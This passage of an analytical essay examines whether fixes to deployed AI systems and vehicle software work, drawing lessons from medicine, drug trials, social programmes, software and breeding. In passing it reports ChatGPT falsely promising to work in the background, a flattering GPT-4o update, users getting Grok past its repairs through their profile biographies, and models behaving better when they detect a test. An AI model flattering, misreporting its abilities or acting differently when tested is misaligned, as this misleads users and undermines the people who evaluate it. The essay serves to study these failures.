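A sensible plan is therefore to release the fix to a small group first, look for serious new harm, and then expand the release before trying to measure a modest benefit. The developer should decide in advance which results would stop the release and keep the old version ready. A rollback can't recover data that an agent has deleted, so riskier tools need smaller first stages or a person's approval.

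A comparison group's usefulness depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update included a comparison group but relied on ratings and usage, which flattery can improve.

### Finding failures from users' reactions

Some failures will reach users because nobody thought to check for them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for these failures in ChatGPT conversations. AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They explain each problem with quotations, and other AI models group similar problems.

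In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a program that deleted entire rows. The response might have looked fine to a grader who saw only the code, but the user came back annoyed and said all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver the result later. It couldn't do this, and the user waited for hours.

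OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules in conversations where the mood worsened. Reviewing these conversations should find more violations than reviewing a random sample of the same size, but most of them may still contain none. For example, if the models broke the rules in 1% of all conversations, they would break them in only about 2% of these. OpenAI did not publish the actual rates.

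The judges also identified differences that users had already reported between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. This suggests the method can detect a broad side effect of an update without anyone specifying it beforehand. More capable judges did better on a separate test with known problems, but OpenAI gave no estimate of how many real failures the judges miss.

Searching for unhappy users misses failures that make people happier. For example, a user may be pleased when ChatGPT calls their bad business plan brilliant. To catch such failures, a developer would also have to examine a random sample of the conversations that seemed to go well.

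## What happens when a regulator checks the fix?

OpenAI chooses which failures to look for in ChatGPT and which results to publish. Companies with driving software on US roads have less freedom, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, can demand their data and test their vehicles. A company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall, even if the remedy is only a software update sent over the internet. If NHTSA doubts the remedy, it can open a recall query, which may lead to another recall.

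NHTSA has done this with Tesla's Autopilot and with Waymo's robotaxis. Both are deployed products.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA examined roughly 1,000 crashes that happened with Autopilot on (ABC 17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

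In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla said in its defect notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The table shows the five changes in the recall update and the concerns NHTSA raised about them in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

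| Problem | Tesla's change | NHTSA's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that they have switched off the steering | A new way to activate Autopilot, which makes the car slow more noticeably when the driver overrides the steering | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can change the setting, even while driving |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | None specific to this change |
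| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered how sensitive this monitoring was |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | None specific to this change |
| Warnings are small | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | None specific to this change |

By late April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering. NHTSA had seen all three types of crash before the recall.

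NHTSA also tested the update with the driver-facing camera covered, and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This is better evidence than the crash count because NHTSA compared both versions under the same conditions. But the test covers only one situation, and the new software may do better when the camera has a clear view. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had done as little as it could get away with, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

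The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash. To find out whether it made crashes less common, NHTSA also needed to know how far people had driven, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Comparing the two groups in the same week would remove the effects of weather and traffic, although owners who install updates promptly may also drive differently.

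That comparison is possible only while many cars lack the update. By January 2026 Tesla had installed it on 98.8% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure the remedy's effect. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and those could have caused any later fall in crashes.

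NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two years after it opened the query.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so nobody in the car can correct a mistake. In autumn 2025, some stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out.

The fault was a side effect of an earlier update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the car moved off. The feature had not caused this before the update, so testing each part alone could have missed the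 problem, much as OpenAI's separate tests missed ChatGPT's flattery.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. They changed the software so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way, and they installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reported that it had validated the change successfully but gave no results. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every affected car had the update. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

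The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars, disagreed. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, but these are weak evidence against the fix because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district had recorded a 20th by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

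The district also helped Waymo test its software in early December, providing seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of trials with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A parking lot differs from a busy street, so the trials may have missed the problem.

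One violation after the fix had a cause that Waymo's change could not have removed. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant was part of the deployed system, so correcting only the software left that weakness in place.

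Austin's schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. When a later fault let its cars drive into closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo did restrict freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. A restriction like this costs the company some business, but it protects people before anyone knows whether the repair works.

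On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also welcomed more discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

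### Did Waymo's fix reduce the violations?

That most incidents happened after the fix doesn't prove the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If there had been ten incidents a week for those nine weeks and then four a week for 30 weeks of school, there would have been 90 incidents before the fix and 120 after it, even though the weekly rate fell by 60%.

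NHTSA's totals would settle this part of the question, but they are marked confidential in the filing, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

After its letter of 20 November, the Austin school district reported at least six more violations by 14 January, including one that day mentioned by the NTSB. That is about 0.75 a week over eight calendar weeks, half the old rate of 1.5. But schools were closed for roughly three of those weeks, and over the other five the rate was 1.2 a week. If the fix had done nothing and violations had continued at random at the old rate, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of seeing six or fewer in five weeks. The Austin count therefore can't show whether the fix reduced violations, but it does show that the fix didn't eliminate them.

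Mileage is also a poor basis for the comparison. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, but most of those miles involved no school bus. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as citing "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

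Suppose this meant 3,000 encounters with stopped buses a week, and the cars illegally passed two of those buses. Confirming that the fix had halved the rate would take about 70,000 encounters with each version of the software, or nearly six months per version. The faulty version wasn't in use that long. But nine weeks would be enough to confirm that the fix had nearly eliminated illegal passes, which is what parents wanted, so Waymo could have published a useful figure.

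A fair comparison of Waymo with human drivers has to account for how many buses each meets. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, including 24 to Waymo. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received one did not receive a second. This doesn't show that tickets worked better on people than the update worked on Waymo's cars, because Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than any one driver. Waymo's small share of the violations also doesn't show that its cars are safer, because they make up a small share of Austin's traffic.

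Waymo's claim of no citations since March could be true even if the November fix was inadequate. Later updates may have solved the problem. The period also included summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket. To judge the November fix, NHTSA would have to look separately at the months before any later change.

### Closing a case is not the same as validating a fix

NHTSA can end an investigation without deciding whether a fix worked. It investigated a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars remotely, and Tesla released several updates to improve detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. The agency closed the case because the incidents were rare and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek noted NHTSA's warning that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Closing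 it was a sensible use of the agency's time, but another company could not conclude from the decision that Tesla's updates worked.

In another case, NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Tesla's more advanced driving software had not warned drivers quickly enough in fog, glare or other poor conditions. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Tesla told the agency newer software would have prevented three of them. Even if that is right, it leaves the other six unaccounted for, and because the claim concerns only past crashes, it doesn't show whether the update might cause new ones.

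### Medical devices: agreeing on the test in advance

Nearly five months after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had calculated how effective parts of the remedy would be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, can settle many such questions before an update exists.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker also sets the result a new version must achieve. If a change stays within the plan and achieves that result, the maker can release it without another application.

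Suppose a device looks for bleeding in brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new types of scanner. Under the plan, each new version must be tested on 200 held-out scans with bleeding and 800 without. It must find at least 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the scans without bleeding. If a new version finds 94% of the bleeds but wrongly flags 13% of the other scans, the maker can't release it under the plan, even if it finds far more bleeds than the old version.

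The plan also has to specify how much evidence is enough. With 200 bleeds, a measured rate of 94% has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably above the 90% limit. With 100 bleeds, the margin would be about 4.7 points, and the true rate might be below the limit.

A plan like this covers most of the tests of a validated correction, including held-out cases, side effects and a standard set beforehand. It works less well for unexpected faults. A maker can plan for new scanners, but Waymo would have struggled to describe its school bus fault before anyone had seen it. The acceptance test also comes before release, so hospitals still have to watch how the new version performs on their own patients.

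### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform the businesses that use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

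These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

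The Act does not specifically require before-and-after measurements of a failure to prove that a correction to a general-purpose model worked. The Commission could ask for such evidence in a particular case. Otherwise, a provider could meet the reporting duty by reporting an incident and describing its fix, without publishing the model's failure rate before or after the fix.

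## What do other fields show about changing complex systems on purpose?

Like AI developers, people in other fields change systems they only partly understand. Doctors treat human bodies, governments run social programmes, engineers repair software with millions of lines of code, and breeders change animals whose genes they mostly can't name. All of these fields have measured how often their changes work. In drug development about nine in ten attempts fail, while breeders can roughly predict the next generation with a single multiplication.

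### Medicine: heart drugs that raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

*Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and used heart recordings to check whether the extra beats went away. The extra beats went away in 1,727 patients (75%), and only those patients entered the main trial, where they randomly received an active drug or a placebo. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of 10 months.

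| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from irregular heartbeat, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in these patients, but nearly five more in every 100 died. The researchers stopped this part of the trial.

A doctor relying on experience would probably not have noticed that the drugs were killing patients. Among 50 such patients, you would expect one or two deaths in 10 months without the drugs and about four with them, and heart attack survivors often die anyway. Milder warning signs didn't help either, because fainting and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups in the final data. The randomised comparison revealed the harm even though the researchers still couldn't explain how the drugs had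 killed people.

CAST is the clearest warning against judging a correction by a substitute for what people want. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it judged a GPT-4o update partly by thumbs-up ratings. The doctors in CAST had a much better reason to trust their substitute, because extra heartbeats did predict sudden death.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease. The US regulator approved the drug in 1985, and CAST began two years later. A follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early, in 1992, because more patients died on the drug.

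Doctors may then have applied CAST's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they stopped giving flecainide to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. The trial's first report had said that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

### How many new drugs succeed?

Drug companies choose candidates from laboratory and animal research, then test them on people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and phase III tests this again in more people and compares the drug with existing treatments.

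*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. Of the programmes that entered phase I, 13.8% led to an approved drug. The rate was 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers treat missing records. When a drug had records for phases I and III but none for phase II, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed phase II. They also tried the older method, which counts only recorded steps, and the same data gave an overall rate of 6.9%. Citeline, a company that sells data on drug development, reports a similar rate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023 in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). Phase II had the lowest success rate, at 28% of programmes.

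A 2014 study put the overall rate higher, at 10.4%, but the decline doesn't necessarily mean that drug companies are getting worse at their job. Citeline points out that they now do more of their work on cancer and may already have found the easier drugs. They also stop more candidates in phase I, where the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. Dropping a weak drug early saves the cost of a large trial, so a lower pass rate in phase I can reflect better judgement. More recently, IQVIA (2026), another data company, reported that success rates across the industry were holding steady.

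Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so a failed programme doesn't always mean the drug didn't work. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed studies going back to 1963 and attributed 77% of failures to biological causes, such as toxicity or lack of benefit. They see this as a reason to replace animal tests with methods based on human biology. Several of them work for groups that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that sell alternatives, and a critic has offered other explanations for the failures. In their reply, *Six decades of evidence*, they say they never claimed that the failures had a single cause. The 77% figure shows that the drugs' effects in people were often disappointing, but it doesn't establish that different preclinical tests would have predicted this.

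### What improved the odds for new drugs?

Evidence from human genetics has helped companies choose better drugs. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a particular protein less active. Comparing them with people who lack the variant is something like running a small human trial of a drug that blocks the protein. If people with the variant are less likely to get a disease, such a drug may prevent or treat it.

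Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. Among pairings that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a marketed drug as those without it. The advantage was greater when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible, but it hardly depended on how strongly the gene variant affected the disease. The advantage was greatest in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works.

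This is a large improvement, but if 10% of drugs usually succeed, about three in four would still fail at 2.6 times that rate. Most of the genetic evidence was also discovered after the drug programmes had begun, so judging it by their past results may exaggerate its value. For example, scientists may study a gene more closely because a drug aimed at it has succeeded. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked whether the genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for diseases caused by a single gene.

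Drug companies have been slow to use this knowledge. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8% of the pairings in active trials, about the same as the 4.2% for pairings companies had abandoned. When genetic evidence did lead to a drug programme, it took an average of 13 years to reach the first human trial.

Choosing suitable patients may also help. In Wong and colleagues' data, the success rate was 10.3% for trials that selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable biological sign such as a gene mutation, and 5.5% for trials that didn't. But companies chose which drugs to test this way, and may have chosen those they already understood better. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports a bigger change at Pfizer, where biomarkers raised phase II success from 19% to 53%. A company can also raise its success rate by making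 near-copies of existing drugs, as Citeline notes, so a higher rate isn't always better for patients.

### Treatments that doctors had to abandon

Some treatments become standard before anyone has tested them properly. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested established practices. In 396 of those 1,644 trials, or about 24%, the established practice was no better than an older or lesser treatment, a result known as a "medical reversal".

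One reversal involved compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Skin damage and other harmful effects occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years if they used a wearable activity tracker and 5.9 kg if they recorded their activity on a website instead.

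Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results, so the reversals don't show that a quarter of medicine doesn't work. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in cancer journals, or about 13% of the 495 trials of established practices. Systematic reviews confirmed just over half of Herrera-Perez and colleagues' reversals, while most of the others had inconclusive reviews or none. Still, the reversals include many treatments that experts recommended and used for years, so a correction's popularity with experts is poor evidence that it works.

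### Social programmes: small average effects and some large successes

Governments often choose social programmes because they seem sensible or worked somewhere else. The best test is to offer a programme to a randomly chosen group of people or schools and compare them with the rest. In *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules* (1987), the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. He added that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect.

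Education trials partly support him. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 trials in Britain and the United States with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average gain was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

But many of the trials were too imprecise to show that a programme had failed, so applying Rossi's law to them can mean mistaking inconclusive results for failures. On average, their 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 standard deviations wide. A trial that found the average gain of 0.06 would therefore typically be consistent with anything from a loss of 0.09, which would be mildly harmful, to a gain of 0.21, which many schools would be delighted with.

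Published successes can be misleading too. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines nudges, which are small changes, such as rewording a letter, meant to encourage people to do something. It compares trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

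DellaVigna and Linos estimated that about 70% of the gap between nudges' effects in journals and in government nudge units' trials came from selective publication, made worse by small trials. Journals had mostly published the nudges that seemed to work well, while the nudge units' data included every trial they had run, so the units' lower figure is a better guide. Any weakening of nudges when governments use them on a large scale could explain only part of the gap. Even the smaller effect is useful, because changing a letter costs very little.

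Rossi's law has clear exceptions. The City University of New York created a programme called ASAP for community college students, many of whom never finish their degrees. It required full-time study and offered frequent meetings with an adviser, tutoring and help with costs. In a randomised trial of 896 students, *Doubling Graduation Rates* (Scrivener and colleagues, 2015) found that 40% of those in the programme graduated within three years, compared with 22% of the others. Three colleges in Ohio then tried the same model with help from the New York team. *Increasing Community College Graduation Rates with a Proven Model* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) reported graduation rates of 35% with the programme and 19% without it.

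ASAP combined so many kinds of help that these trials can't show which mattered most. The Ohio colleges avoided this problem by copying the whole programme. If a fix worked on one model, a developer might likewise apply all of it to a second model, as long as that model responded in the same way.

### When planners don't know enough to make a plan

Unlike the programmes in these trials, the one described in *Getting Real about Unknowns in Complex Policy Work* (Andrews, 2021) never started. A 1999 World Bank education project in Mozambique set aside $4.3 million for girls' education but spent none of it. A later evaluation blamed the planners for poor preparation. The next large project, which began in 2011, included equality between boys and girls among its aims but dropped that aim in 2015.

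Andrews thinks better planning wouldn't have been enough. Development projects gather most of their knowledge before approval, and staff then find it hard to change course because major changes need new approval. This approach works only if people can find out in advance what they need to know. He distinguishes seven degrees of "unknown".

| Degree | What planners know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
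| 0 | What will happen | Follow the plan |
| 1 | All the possibilities and their probabilities | Calculate the risk |
| 2 | All the possibilities but not their probabilities | Monitor progress and plan for flexibility |
| 3 | That they lack an answer someone could find | Do research |
| 4 | Several conflicting answers that they can't reconcile | Experiment and try to reach agreement |
| 5 | Too little to predict, because the answer keeps changing or depends on local conditions | Adapt as events unfold |
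| 6 | Nothing about their own blind spots | Ask outsiders for their view |

In his view, ordinary planning can handle degrees 0 to 3, but girls' education in Mozambique involved degrees 4 to 6. For example, people did not agree on what would help girls or how to measure it, and planners repeatedly assumed political support they didn't have.

The scores are the weakest part of his argument, as he partly admits. He assigned them himself from project documents, without consulting the people involved, and chose the higher degree whenever he was unsure. He also already knew that the programme had failed when he scored it. Better evidence comes from the rest of Mozambique's education policy. The same kind of planning succeeded in building schools and raising enrolment, where the steps were well known, but it didn't do much to improve learning.

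### Software: faulty repairs and disappointing improvements

Software engineers make many faulty repairs, even though they can usually read the code they are changing, run it as often as they like and undo a change that goes wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were wrong and affected users. The figure was 39% for bugs that depend on the timing of several processes running at once, which are hard to reproduce.

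One reason for the faulty fixes was that some developers didn't know the code well. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the faulty fixes. This suggests that it would help to have people who know the code write the repairs, or at least review them, although the study didn't test this. *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes* (Park and colleagues, 2012) found that 22% to 33% of resolved bugs in three open-source projects needed more than one attempt.

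A failure rate of 20% is tolerable when engineers can detect a bad fix and try again. If each attempt has the same 20% chance of failing, fixing a bug takes an average of $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ attempts, and fewer than 1 in 100 bugs remain after three. Engineers also commonly add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, then run it after every later change. The test catches that bug if it returns, but new bugs that no test covers can still go undetected.

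Improving a product is harder than fixing a bug, because a bug fix restores behaviour that someone has already specified, while nobody knows in advance what users will prefer. Companies test such improvements with A/B tests. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and Longbotham, 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve. The book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) put the rate at 10% to 20% for heavily optimised products such as the search engines Bing and Google.

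These tests can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. *Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show very poor search results to some users. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. The researchers recommended measuring how often people came back to Bing, which is a better sign of whether they found it useful.

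### Breeding: prediction without understanding the mechanism

Breeders choose the animals or plants with the most desirable traits and let them reproduce. They can predict the result with the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, and $R$ is the expected improvement in their offspring. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on.

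Suppose the hens in a flock lay an average of 250 eggs a year. A breeder chooses hens that average 260, along with males of equal genetic merit, so $S = 10$. If $h^2 = 0.3$, then $R = 3$ and the daughters should average about 253 eggs. The other seven eggs of the chosen hens' advantage came from things they don't pass on, such as better food or luck.

Breeders estimate heritability by measuring how closely relatives resemble each other, so they don't need to know which genes are involved. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for kernel oil content in 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance. *100 Generations of Selection for Oil and Protein in Corn* (Dudley and Lambert, 2004) reports that oil content eventually rose from about 5% to about 20%. Predictions based on heritability are most reliable over a few generations, because heritability can change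 as selection uses up genetic variation or as living conditions change.

Knowing more about genes has made breeding faster. Dairy breeders used to wait years to see how much milk a bull's daughters gave, but they can now estimate his value from his DNA soon after birth. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) found that after this change, the yearly rate of genetic improvement in American Holstein cattle rose by 50% to 100% for milk production and three- to fourfold for traits with low heritability.

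Breeding animals for one trait often changes others. *Undesirable Side Effects of Selection for High Production Efficiency in Farm Animals* (Rauw et al., 1998) reviews more than 100 reports of problems with health, metabolism and reproduction in chickens, pigs and cattle. Breeders can calculate such effects in advance, but only for traits they have measured. For example, if the genes that add one egg a year also tend to reduce bone strength by 0.2 units, a gain of three eggs should reduce it by about 0.6 units.

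Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce the total laid by a group. If an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year than a peaceful one, but injures her neighbours so that each of the other eight lays 20 fewer, the cage produces 140 fewer eggs a year overall. A breeder who counts each hen's eggs will still choose the aggressive hen.

In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), William Muir selected whole families of hens instead of individual birds. He housed each family together and kept or rejected it according to how the family did as a group. Yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

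Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so he couldn't rule out that conditions in the group cages also improved between generations. Craig and Muir later kept selected, unselected and commercial hens in the same type of group cage, and the selected hens again had fewer deaths. Muir's breeding programme worked without identifying genes for aggression, because the selection target now included the harm that hens did to each other.

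### Which of these fields does AI correction resemble?

The fields count success so differently that their rates don't form a league table, but the differences help explain what makes deliberate change easier.

| Type of change | What counts as success | How often it succeeds | Usual wait for a first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Approval after entering human trials | About 7% to 14% | Years |
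| Large education programme | Better results for pupils | Average gain of 0.06 standard deviations | Months or years |
| Software bug fix | No fault found in the fix | At most about 75% to 85% in four operating systems | Minutes for tests, longer in use |
| Change to an online product | Improvement in the chosen measure | About 10% to 33% | Days or weeks |
| Selective breeding | Change in the chosen trait | Usually close to the prediction over a few generations | One generation |

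Online companies get results within weeks, but most of their ideas still fail. They do well because they lose little when an idea fails and can quickly try another. Breeders may have to wait years for a result, but they can predict it fairly well and repeat the process for decades. Drug development is so difficult because companies predict results poorly and each failure is slow and expensive.

AI developers can try some corrections quickly and cheaply, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. They can also make an exact copy of a system, which doctors can't do with a patient, and give both copies the same conversation, one with the correction and one without. CAST needed hundreds of patients in each group partly because no two patients are alike. Using identical copies avoids that problem, but developers still have to run each conversation several times because a model's answers vary.

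This advantage disappears when the outcome depends on people. A developer can copy ChatGPT but can't copy a lonely user to see whether she would have become dependent on a different version. To find out, OpenAI would need to randomly assign users to different versions and follow them for months, much as the CAST researchers did with their patients. Medical findings also stay useful for longer, because the human body changes very little from one decade to the next. Doctors still use the results of a trial from 1989, whereas a chatbot can change several times in a year. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, which a patient's heart can't do.

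Correcting a deployed AI system differs from running a social programme mainly in delivery. Mozambique's girls' education project failed before it reached any girls, while a chatbot's developer can send a new version to every user within a day or so. But users respond to changes as people do in any social programme, and some look for ways around a correction. After xAI had repaired Grok's instructions several times, users got it to produce offensive posts through their profile biographies.

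Correcting an AI system is most like repairing software when the fault is in the ordinary code or the instructions around the model, as it was in Grok in July 2025. The comparison is much weaker when the fault is in the model's weights. Tests of a model are also less conclusive than tests of ordinary software, because a model that passes once may fail the next time it gets the same question.

Training a model is more like breeding, since both select for a result without specifying the internal changes that produce it. Developers have a better comparison group than breeders do, because a saved checkpoint stays exactly the same while an unselected flock slowly changes. But developers have no equivalent of heritability, a number they could measure beforehand to predict how much a given amount of training will change a behaviour. They are also less able than breeders to predict side effects,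 such as emergent misalignment, although Ong and colleagues' forecasts for steering are a step towards the kind of prediction breeders can make.

The best comparison therefore depends on the fault. For the rail company's false refund promises, the developer can write down the correct answer, test a fix on thousands of conversations overnight and try again if it fails, as a software engineer would. A chatbot that slowly makes people more dependent on it poses a problem closer to the one the heart doctors faced, because the score for each reply might improve while the users get worse.

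## Is the limit ignorance of what works, or lack of money, staff and computing power?

A developer may fail to correct a fault because it lacks the resources, or because it doesn't know what would work. The rail company would lack resources if it knew that 5,000 sample conversations in Spanish would stop its chatbot from making false promises to Spanish speakers, but couldn't pay anyone to write the conversations. If it had already trained the chatbot on such conversations without stopping the false promises, and nobody knew what to try next, it would face operational ignorance, which means not knowing which action will reliably produce the wanted change.

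"Operational ignorance" is a descriptive phrase and not an established term, but several scholars have written about the same problem in other words.

### Why know-how grows unevenly

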